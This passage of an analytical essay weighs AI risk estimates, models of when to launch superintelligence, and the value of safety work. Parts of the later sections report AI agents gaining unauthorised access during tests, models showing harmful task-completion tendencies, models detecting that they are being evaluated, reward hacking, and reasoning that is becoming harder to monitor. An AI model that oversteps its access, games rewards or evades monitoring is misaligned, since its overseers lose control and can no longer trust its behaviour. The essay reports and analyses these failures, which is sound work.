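In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI may transform society as electricity did, but over decades rather than in one sudden, decisive step. An invention has little effect until people build useful products with it and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, for example, because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and retrain the staff. They also distinguish ability from power, arguing that a very capable AI can do only what people let it do, and that people can limit its permissions, monitor it and keep it away from critical systems.

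The surveys of company executives support them on adoption, since most firms that use AI have seen no effect on employment or productivity. Their view also fits the most likely outcome in the panel's forecasts, that AI will be a technology of the century. Progress in mathematics doesn't refute their view, because AI can prove theorems without hospitals or factories changing how they work.

However, slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion, since AI companies can use a new system in their own research immediately. The July 2026 incident is also some evidence against the claim that ordinary controls will be enough, since the agents got past controls at a leading company. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that companies learn from such failures, as airlines learn from crashes. This is a good answer if failures stay small enough to learn from, but the two sides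 disagree about whether they will.

### How likely a very bad outcome is

In the product *p* × *r* × *d* × *V*, *r* is the chance that things go badly if advanced AI arrives. Grace and colleagues asked about this almost directly in 2023. They told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and to divide 100 percent among long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Smaller groups answered questions about extinction without that assumption.

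| What respondents estimated | Number | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

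The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. In answer to the conditional question, one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25 percent or more. Still, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

The last row of the table shows why these figures need caution. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and the wording probably made loss of control easier to imagine. Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted for the survey took part.

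The 2022 tournament's figures for extinction from AI by 2100 were lower, at 0.38 percent for superforecasters and 3 percent for AI experts, but they include the possibility that advanced AI never arrives. Dividing them by 0.8, the later panel's chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100, gives conditional estimates of about 0.5 and 4 percent. The conversion is rough because the figures come from different people and years. The estimates also leave out catastrophes that people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship. Ord's one in ten is also unconditional, so his figure for *r* must be at least 10 percent.

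Reasonable estimates of *r* therefore differ by a factor of 20 or more. All of them are judgements, because there are no past cases of creating advanced AI from which to calculate a frequency. They differ far more than most estimates of the chance that AI will come first, so the choice of *r* has a correspondingly larger effect on the estimated value of safety work.

### Importance and influence

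Even if the arrival of advanced AI turned out to be the most important event in history, individuals might have as little influence over it as Garfinkel thinks they had over the steam engine. By contrast, the writing of the US Constitution was a much smaller event than the arrival of steam power, but the 55 delegates who met to write it had far more influence over its results than individuals had over the results of steam power.

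Some of the mechanisms that would make AI important could also limit most people's influence. If competition pushed companies to move as fast as possible, one company's caution might change very little. If one company were far ahead, its leaders might have enormous influence and everyone else almost none.

People's ability to influence the outcome could also change quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some safeguards, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. One likely reason is that a government with a decisive lead has little to gain from signing. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that the opportunity to act may disappear once an explosion begins. If so, people would have to act before they knew much about the systems they were trying to influence.

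## Whether AI should come before or after other dangers are reduced

If advanced AI went well, it could reduce other dangers, for example by designing vaccines quickly or helping governments avoid wars. Some people conclude that humanity should build it soon, before a war or plague happens. Others would rather wait, because safety researchers need time and the other dangers may be small enough to live with for a few more decades. People on both sides can accept premises 1 to 3 but disagree about whether advanced AI should come before or after other dangers are reduced. That disagreement affects whether someone should try to speed AI up, slow it down, make it safer or work on something else, such as pandemics.

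### State risks and step risks

State risks, such as asteroid strikes, build up over time, while people face a step risk, such as a dangerous operation, only once. If a patient has a 2 percent chance of dying in the operation, delaying it from May to June doesn't change that chance unless the surgeon improves.

A state risk is a reason to leave the vulnerable condition as soon as possible. With a step risk, as the EA Forum notes, there is no general presumption for or against postponing the step. Whether to postpone depends on what people would do with the extra time.

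Deciding when to operate is harder if the operation would cure a dangerous condition. A heart patient who delays surgery risks a fatal attack every month, but may get a better surgeon. Most arguments about timing treat building superintelligence like this operation. Building it is a step risk, a danger faced once during a transition, but success may end or reduce the state risks, which add up the longer we wait.

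The comparison treats the creation of AI as a single event. But if powerful systems stayed hard to control for decades, or rival countries kept building new ones, AI would add a state risk of its own, and the danger would continue after the first launch.

### The preferred order of arrival

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compared superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology, which he feared people would use in war or terrorism. If superintelligence came first, it might remove the danger from nanotechnology, whereas in the reverse order people would have to survive nanotechnology and then face superintelligence. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

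Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* develops this into a general argument that if humanity has to face both AI and some other dangerous technology, it should prefer to face AI first. The reason given is that a well-made superintelligence could reduce the danger from asteroids, engineered diseases and nanotechnology, but surviving those dangers does little to make AI safe.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and another technology has an 8 percent chance. If AI comes first and removes the other danger, humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the other technology comes first, humanity faces both dangers, and the chance falls to 0.92 × 0.8, or about 74 percent.

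But this assumes that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, and a later arrival would give researchers longer to make it safe. In this example, facing AI second is better if the delay cuts its risk from 20 percent to below 13 percent, since 0.92 × 0.87 is also about 80 percent. If the risk fell by one percentage point a year, that would take seven years. The asymmetry is therefore a good reason to build AI first only if waiting would make AI very little safer.

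By 2014 Bostrom was less keen on hurrying AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, notes for an online reading group on his book, he judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI. He also thought that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad for the long-run future, because it would bring machine intelligence sooner and let people build it with less understanding.

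His main proposal was *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risk (quoted in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument). This can change which technologies arrive first without leaving safety researchers less time. For example, governments could require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check what their customers order, instead of rushing to build AI before small groups can make new diseases.

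The reconstruction also contains an argument against slowing AI down. The argument is that society will prepare seriously for superintelligence only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early will take longer because it has less existing technology to build on, which gives people more time to prepare. The argument was reasonable in 2014, but it is no longer a reason to go faster because the large research effort has now begun.

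The asymmetry may be weaker than it looks. Bayesian Investor (2014), a blogger who reviewed the book, doubted that building AI before copies of human brains would remove the risks from those copies. Some of the risks might remain if several independently designed AI systems were only loosely coordinated. The risk of war could also remain, since rival governments with their own AI systems might start a new arms race. If AI removed only half of the 8 percent danger in the example above, facing AI first would give a 77 percent chance of surviving both dangers. A delay would then only need to cut AI's risk to about 16.5 percent to do as well.

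### How dangerous it is to wait

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese compares the two kinds of danger from an *impersonal* perspective, which counts everyone who might ever live. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each extra year of safety research would reduce this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, he puts the state risk from nature, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at only about 0.003 percentage points a year, so each year of delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. If these were the only other dangers, waiting a thousand years would add only about 3 percentage points of risk.

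Other new technologies make delaying AI more dangerous. McAleese treats engineered pandemics and dangers nobody has thought of yet as step risks, since they would arrive with particular inventions. Ord's estimates for these risks add up to about 8 percent over the century, close to his 10 percent for AI. McAleese therefore thinks the best argument for hurrying is that AI might arrive in time to help with these dangers. He doesn't find this argument convincing, because hurrying would also leave less time for safety research.

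The 8 percent, spread evenly over a century, would be about 0.08 percentage points a year, still only a twelfth of what McAleese thinks a year of safety research removes. His figure for safety research is the weakest part of the comparison, because it amounts to a guess that the problem would take 50 years to solve at a steady pace. He argues that an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough, which is true for the state risks, but for the step risks a figure ten times too high would nearly eliminate the advantage of waiting. The yearly average also understates the danger from a step risk that is about to arrive. If small groups could make extinction-level diseases within five years, a decade's delay would expose humanity to most of that danger.

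Kenzi Amodei, whose views appear in *Superintelligence 27*, gives a stranger reason to worry about delaying AI. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but no sign that any civilisation has spread through space. Something must therefore make it extremely hard for a star to give rise to such a civilisation. This obstacle, called the *Great Filter*, may lie in humanity's future. It probably isn't runaway AI, because an AI that spread through space would be as visible as a civilisation that did. On this argument, people should worry more about other dangers, particularly early ones that nobody has identified. But the obstacle could just as well be in the past, since nobody knows how rarely life begins. It could also still be AI, if AIs destroy their makers but don't spread through space. The argument is a reason not to be too confident in low estimates of background risk, but it doesn't provide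 a better estimate.

### A model of the best time to launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) lists several mathematical models of this choice in a footnote. In one of the simplest, D. Binder (2021) weighs the background risk that builds up before launch against the risk of the launch itself.

Let *L* be the background hazard rate, the same quantity as *c* in the calculation of what comes first. Let *x*(*t*) be the chance that a superintelligence launched in year *t* causes an existential catastrophe, and let *S*(*t*) be the chance that civilisation survives until then. If a successful launch ends the other dangers, then

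chance of success = *S*(*t*) × (1 − *x*(*t*))

Suppose safety research reduces *x* at a rate of *m* a year. If *m* is 10 percent, a risk of 20 percent falls by about two percentage points in the first year, and a risk of 10 percent by about one. Now consider waiting a little longer. In that time, a fraction *L* of the remaining chance of survival disappears, which costs *L* × (1 − *x*). Safety research meanwhile gains *m* × *x*. Waiting is worthwhile for as long as the gain is larger than the cost, and the two are equal when

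*x* = *L* / (*L* + *m*)

If *m* is 10 percent, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 1 percent if *L* is 0.1 percent a year, or about 9 percent if *L* is 1 percent a year. Starting from a risk of 20 percent, this means waiting about 30 years in the first case and about eight in the second.

The formula also implies that people should accept a higher risk if safety research is slow. With *L* at 0.1 percent and *m* at 1 percent, they should launch when the risk has fallen to about 9 percent, because waiting for 1 percent would take too long. If *x* can't fall, they should launch immediately, however dangerous the AI is. A constant background hazard will eventually destroy civilisation, so the model treats never launching as certain failure.

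People can reject that last result because it assumes that only superintelligence can reduce the background hazard. If arms control and better vaccines could reduce *L* towards zero, the acceptable launch risk would also fall towards zero, and a world that never built superintelligence could have a long future.

Different decision-makers will also use different values of *L*. A government that fears nuclear attack may care mainly about its own survival and put *L* at 1 percent when the figure for all humanity is 0.1 percent. It would launch advanced AI at a risk of 9 percent, although humanity should wait until the risk falls to 1 percent. If safety researchers published a technique that cut the risk from 12 percent to 8, the government might therefore launch straight away, before a treaty or further research could cut the risk again.

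### When nobody can choose the date

So far the model assumes that somebody can choose the launch date. If competition between companies or countries fixes the date instead, the results change a lot.

The following calculation uses invented inputs and doesn't come from Binder. Suppose the launch risk starts at 20 percent, *m* is 10 percent and *L* is 0.1 percent a year. One possible improvement is for safety researchers to double *m*, and another is for people working on pandemics and nuclear weapons to halve *L*.

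| When the launch happens | Chance of success | Gain from doubling *m* | Gain from halving *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the best moment | 96.1% | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| After 3 years | 84.9% | 3.8 points | 0.13 points |
| After 24 years | 95.9% | 1.6 points | 1.2 points |
| After 40 years | 95.7% | 0.3 points | 1.9 points |

If people can choose the launch date freely, only the ratio of *L* to *m* affects the chance of success, so each improvement raises it by the same amount, from 96.1 to 97.7 percent. Faster safety research lets people launch sooner, and a safer world lets them wait longer.

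If the launch will happen in three years whatever anyone does, doubling *m* does about 30 times as much good as halving *L*. The chance of another existential catastrophe in those three years is only 0.3 percent, so halving *L* can't achieve much, while the launch risk will still be about 15 percent. The advantage shrinks as the date moves further away, and beyond about 26 years halving *L* does more good. Safety work therefore has the advantage over reducing background risk when AI's arrival is *near and uncontrollable*. Its arrival before humanity destroys itself doesn't favour either, since AI also comes first about 96 percent of the time in the last row of the table.

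The result for a three-year date doesn't depend on high estimates of AI risk, as long as the estimates of *x* and *L* come from the same people. The superforecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament implied a launch risk of about 0.5 percent and a background hazard of about 0.01 percent a year. With those figures, doubling *m* does about six times as much good as halving *L*. With the experts' figures, about 4 percent and 0.04 percent a year, it does about 13 times as much.

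However, the comparison is between equal proportional changes, which may have very different costs. A billion dollars might halve the risk from engineered pandemics but barely affect *m*. The model can't show whether safety work reduces *x* in practice.

The table also supports delay. Being free to choose the launch date, rather than being forced to launch after three years, raises the chance of success by 11 points, almost three times the gain from doubling *m*. If people could get that much control over the date, it would help more than either improvement. A shorter delay might bring part of the benefit.

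### Bostrom's case for people alive today

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence if only people who already exist count. This is a *person-affecting view*, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Disease and old age are a much larger hazard to existing people than nuclear war, because they will kill nearly all of them. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

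In his simplest model, people choose between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

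This is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that the average person had 60 left, the threshold would be 33 percent.

People can also wait, and Bostrom's next model allows for this. Let *h* be the yearly death rate now, which is 1/40 or 2.5 percent, and let *k* be the rate after a successful launch, about 0.07 percent. Using *m* for the speed of safety progress, as in Binder's model, the formula in his appendix implies that the best moment to launch is when

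*x* = (*h* − *k*) / (*h* + *m*)

This is almost the same as Binder's result, with ordinary death replacing extinction. With *m* at 10 percent, the acceptable risk is about 19 percent, compared with 1 percent for humanity's survival with *L* at 0.1 percent. The difference comes from whose survival matters, so someone can accept everything Binder assumes about technology and still reach Bostrom's conclusion by counting only people alive today.

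The formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Annual falls in risk are relative here, so a fall of 10 percent turns a risk of 20 percent into 18 percent. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and safety research makes moderate progress, because a short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and most people will die before it helps them if it is very slow.

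Bostrom then considers how other assumptions change the best time to launch. If people discount future years of life by 3 percent a year, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about two and a half years, because the centuries of extra life are worth less to them. People who dislike gambling with their lives should also wait somewhat longer. The best time to launch is sooner if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. Giving extra weight to the worst off also favours launching sooner, because the old, the sick and the very poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

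His most practical suggestion is to pause for months or a few years once the advanced AI system exists, which is the best plan in many of his scenarios. In some, people should also hurry to reach that stage. Before the system exists, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, before the easy discoveries run out.

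He also models safety tests. The decision-maker knows only that the risk is one of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 percent risk eight times in ten, so a few tests can't distinguish them. A few tests can identify a system with a 95 percent risk, because it nearly always fails. Launching after good results and waiting after bad ones is therefore better than fixing a launch date, but only if the people in charge would really wait.

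### Objections to the 2026 paper

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation, and he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Critics think these omissions matter more than he allows.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to counting only existing people, and to counting their well-being instead of their preferences. He suspects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 20 percent or even 1 percent. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he suggests asking for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

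When Bostrom posted the paper online, many commenters made similar points. One wrote that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves this out. Bostrom replied that the paper does consider love for one's family. He argued that caring about grandchildren favours waiting and caring about grandparents favours speed, so the two roughly cancel out. That is a fair answer about living relatives, but it doesn't cover people's wish for humanity to continue after they and everyone they know have died.

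Even a little concern for future generations makes the acceptable delay much longer. One commenter suggested assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the longest wait those people would accept is nearly 11 years, compared with eight months for people who care only about themselves. The longer wait lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent. Bostrom's short delays therefore depend on giving future generations no weight.

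Bostrom answered that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethics, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also argued that governments behave more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. His critics accepted this but replied that a government can care less about future people than about its citizens and still not be indifferent to human extinction.

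Another commenter based an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom writes that his probability of doom could more generally stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a treatment could kill 97 percent of people for certain and give the rest 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years, so the simple model favours the treatment over 40 years for everyone. Most people would find this monstrous. Bostrom could reply that his version is fairer because it gives everyone the same chance. But the example still shows that average life expectancy is a poor guide to such a choice.

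Some objections concern facts more than ethics. Bostrom compares normal life, long life and death, but leaves out the possibility that a few people might use AI to keep everyone else in servitude, which could be worse than death. People may also be able to live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident of a 90 percent fall in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which one commenter called a glaring omission. Elsewhere in the discussion, he wrote that longevity medicine had so far progressed slowly, but agreed that more progress would make the best wait longer. *Superintelligence 27* had made the same point about the 2014 book, arguing that people with a person-affecting view should fear existential risk again once they have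 even a modest chance of very long lives.

Häggström also thinks Bostrom's disclaimers serve as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom make a vivid case for speed and, when challenged, answer that he was only exploring one perspective. Häggström fears that powerful people will take the paper literally. A summary by Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, gives some support to the worry about how readers will remember it. In *Import AI 445*, Clark gave his summary the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". His next line does mention that pausing near the end might make sense, but the heading leaves out that the conclusion ignores future generations.

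Still, Bostrom is right that waiting has a downside. Anyone who wants a 30-year halt for humanity's sake is asking people who are old or ill now to give up whatever chance superintelligence would have given them of living longer. Defenders of delay should admit this and argue that the benefits outweigh it.

### How and when to pause

Both models assume that waiting simply allows more safety research, but Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse to pause again later. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Computer chips could keep improving during the pause, making AI progress explosive when it ended. A temporary halt might also become permanent by default.

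He is most sympathetic to a pause by a leading company that uses its lead for extra precautions. This needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends when a competitor catches up, which he thinks would take a few months. A global ban could last for decades, but he worries that enforcing it might require something close to a totalitarian system.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord is more hopeful about a long moratorium. He agrees that one could provoke a backlash or leave many companies just below the limit, ready to race when it lifted. But he thinks it could also become normal and discourage investors from betting on its end, which would make it easier to keep. If chip stockpiles were a concern, governments could restrict the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. Nobody has tried a long moratorium on advanced AI, so neither man has much evidence about which effects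 would be larger.

The background hazard may also depend on AI itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI progress could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely, and that widely available AI could help terrorists make diseases. It proposes that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. If the paper is right, a race to launch early could raise *L*, and so could a long wait during which many people have access to dangerous but not superintelligent systems.

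So a pause just before superintelligence may bring both faster safety research and a higher background hazard. Suppose an early halt has the original values, with *m* at 10 percent and *L* at 0.1 percent a year, while a late pause has *m* at 50 percent and *L* at 1 percent. Starting from a risk of 20 percent in both cases, the early halt gives a 96.1 percent chance of success but takes 30 years, so it would have to last through perhaps seven American presidential elections. The late pause gives a 93.6 percent chance and takes less than five years, but it would require the leading companies to stop when they were most tempted to launch.

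### When to favour speed, delay or safety work

From the impersonal perspective, with a launch risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, launching immediately is best only if *L* is at least 2.5 percent a year. That is 25 times the rate implied by Ord's estimates, and well above even the pessimistic figure of 1 percent. Speed could also be justified if safety research were nearly useless. With *L* at 0.1 percent, *m* would have to be 0.4 percent a year or less. People who want to build AI quickly for the sake of humanity's long-run survival should therefore say whether they think *L* is that high or safety research is that ineffective. It is easier to argue for speed for the sake of those alive today, but that requires defending giving later generations little or no weight.

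Delay is better when the launch risk is high, researchers can use the time, and the delay doesn't make the world much more dangerous. The delay also has to be achievable. An attempt at a global halt that stopped only the most careful companies would leave the launch date nearly unchanged and could raise the launch risk.

Safety work helps in more of these cases than speed or delay does. It reduces the risk of a launch that nobody can postpone, and if people can postpone it, they need researchers to use the extra time. McAleese calls such work "robustly positive", meaning very likely to do good across a wide range of scenarios. He doesn't say the same of speeding AI up or slowing it down, since either could easily backfire. The exception among safety work is a technique that tempts someone to launch too early.

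Work on pandemics and nuclear weapons also becomes more valuable if a long delay is likely. The timing argument gives people who expect AI in three years little reason to choose that work. But people campaigning for a 30-year halt are relying on civilisation to survive that long, so they should want more people to work on preventing pandemics and wars.

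## How much safety work can change, and when to do it

Models of the best launch date take the speed of safety research as given, but someone with money to donate or a career to choose needs to know whether one more grant or researcher would make AI safer. This question matters more than whether advanced AI will arrive before humanity destroys itself, but there is much less evidence on it.

### The value of the next million dollars

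The formula *p* × *r* × *d* × *V* leaves out the possibility that safety work arrives too late or goes out of date. A version that allows for this is

gain = *q* × *f* × *V*

Here *q* is the chance that advanced AI arrives before anything stops it and while the work still matters. It can't be higher than *p* and may be much lower. A five-year project doesn't help if AI arrives in the third year, and a technique for controlling today's models may be useless on the models of 2060. The middle term, *f*, is how much one more unit of work lowers the chance of a bad outcome if AI arrives (*r* × *d* in the earlier formula). *V* is still what is at stake.

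Suppose that the bad outcome is extinction and that *V* counts only the 8 billion people alive today. An optimist thinks a billion dollars of safety work would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, so that a million dollars lowers it by 1 in 100,000. A pessimist thinks a billion dollars would lower it by only a thousandth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million for each million dollars. These are the expected numbers of lives that a million dollars would save:

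| | Pessimist about *f* | Optimist about *f* |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.5 | 40 | 40,000 |
| *q* = 0.95 | 76 | 76,000 |

Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.95 nearly doubles the gain, while moving from the pessimist's *f* to the optimist's multiplies it by 1,000. With *q* at 0.5, saving a life costs $25,000 on the pessimist's view and $25 on the optimist's. Neither value of *f* is absurd, and the true value could also be zero, or negative if the work backfires.

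### What safety methods achieve now

Developers train a model to behave well, test whether the training worked and monitor the model while people use it. Anthropic's research page *Alignment* describes training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, then checking that it stays honest and harmless in a wide range of situations. Anthropic also uses classifiers, filters meant to stop people from getting help with chemical or biological weapons.

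Some of the progress is measurable. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways around its filters. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by January 2027, a method that could find them at least as well as the programme's hundreds of participants combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' attacks on its biological weapons filters. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had announced the test in advance, which makes the result more convincing than a success described only afterwards.

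Researchers have also made progress in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that nobody can read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe such a list in words and another to recover the numbers from the description alone. They rewarded the pair when the recovered numbers were close to the originals, so the description had to contain information about the original list.

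Anthropic used this tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some cases, the descriptions revealed internal activity indicating that the model was being tested, although nothing it had written suggested this. This matters because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them all. But the tool is trained to produce descriptions that help recover numbers, and a description could do that without accurately describing the model's reasoning, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

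Other researchers have looked for signs of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend, such as by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear signal inside models when they do this, and describes detectors that need little enough computation to pick it up in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial reason to present them well.

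Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on explaining neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for bad intentions that they don't put into words. Smith describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These two leading teams' decisions suggest that practical tools are now useful enough to concentrate on, but they also make it seem less likely that researchers will soon understand a model well enough to guarantee that it is safe.

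### Where the methods fall short

The most serious recent failures happened during safety testing. Besides the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reported three incidents in July 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the Institute's own tests, in which testers had given the model internet access on purpose. In all four cases, the testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking, so the incidents are better evidence of the models' underlying tendencies than of how the products customers use behave.

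*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blames poor security and two faults in the company's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in published reports on earlier models, but its training methods had not removed them, which shows that a field can get steadily better at measuring a danger without reducing it much.

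Some monitoring methods may also get worse as models improve. People can now often tell what a model is planning by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful could degrade. Some of the new work on reading models' internal activity may therefore only replace monitoring ability that researchers are losing.

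Outsiders will soon be able to check more of this. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk teams have. It has also begun to publish figures on how well people oversee the AI agents that work on its systems. Such figures could eventually give better evidence about *f* if they run long enough to compare years with more and less safety spending.

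### From current models to extinction

None of this evidence measures how safety work affects the risk of extinction, because nobody can compare worlds that did safety research with worlds that didn't. Researchers can only measure how a method affects today's models and estimate what that implies for later ones. Results from today's models are a poor guide to later ones because today's failures are survivable. A monitor that catches 99 out of 100 dangerous actions is very useful now, but the one it misses might be fatal if the system were powerful enough.

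The estimate depends heavily on steps that nobody has observed, as an invented example shows. Suppose a $100 million research programme finds a way to prevent 90 percent of one kind of bad behaviour in current models, and that this behaviour accounts for a tenth of the danger from advanced AI. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that the method still works on advanced AI, and a 50 percent chance that the company that builds advanced AI uses it. The programme then removes 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 2 percent, of the risk. If the risk started at 5 percent, each million dollars lowers it by about 1 in 90,000, which is close to the optimist's figure.

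Now suppose the experiment on current models is just as successful, but there is a 90 percent chance that somebody else would have found the method in time anyway. The benefit falls to 1 in 900,000. If the chance that the method still works on advanced AI is also 1 percent instead of 50, the benefit falls to about 1 in 44 million, close to the pessimist's figure.

Indirect evidence still has some value. If researchers couldn't make today's models any safer, it would be hard to believe that they could do so with more capable ones. Results from 2026 are also more relevant if advanced AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2060, because advanced systems built that soon would probably resemble the ones researchers are testing now.

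### People, money and diminishing returns

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and 500 did other work such as policy. The 80,000 Hours figure is a few thousand, perhaps because it covers a wider range of problems and is more recent. A growing share of the research comes from outside the dedicated field. Of 954 papers on AI safety in 2026, only 150 had support from a safety organisation or funder.

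Money is becoming less scarce too. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, one of the two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation, expects wealth from AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That covers all causes, so safety may receive only a small part of it. Some of the new money is going into this year's American elections, as *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) describes.

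Berger's forecast depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so, according to Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, but the money still depends on how well the industry does. Chen asked several people how likely it was that the leading companies would lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One said that Claude's estimate was 10 percent, and that their own would be higher if anything. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for safety would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. This argument has some merit, since funding would be plentiful when advanced AI looked close and scarce when it looked distant. But the money's dependence on the industry also means that many of the people paying for independent scrutiny of AI companies own shares in them.

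As a field grows, each new person usually achieves less, because earlier arrivals have taken the best projects. Suppose each doubling of the workforce lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Growing from 1,000 people to 2,000 takes 1,000 newcomers, but the next doubling takes 2,000, so each of them contributes half as much. On this assumption, one more person in 2025 achieved a little over a third of what one more person did in 2022. The assumption may be too pessimistic, because researchers now have far more capable models to study and to help them. Still, the case for AI safety used to depend heavily on how few people worked on it, so advocates should use current workforce figures.

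Extra money and extra people may also have very different effects. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars if AI arrived very soon, because there would be too little time to start projects and train staff. In that case, an experienced researcher would help a great deal, while another billion dollars would help rather little.

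### The climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that *f* may be negative, whereas the lowest value considered so far is about zero. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk, she will fall from higher up and perhaps die, whereas a fall from four feet would only break some bones. Giving her the chalk would therefore be wrong, even though it is a safety device.

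The argument about AI has the same four premises:

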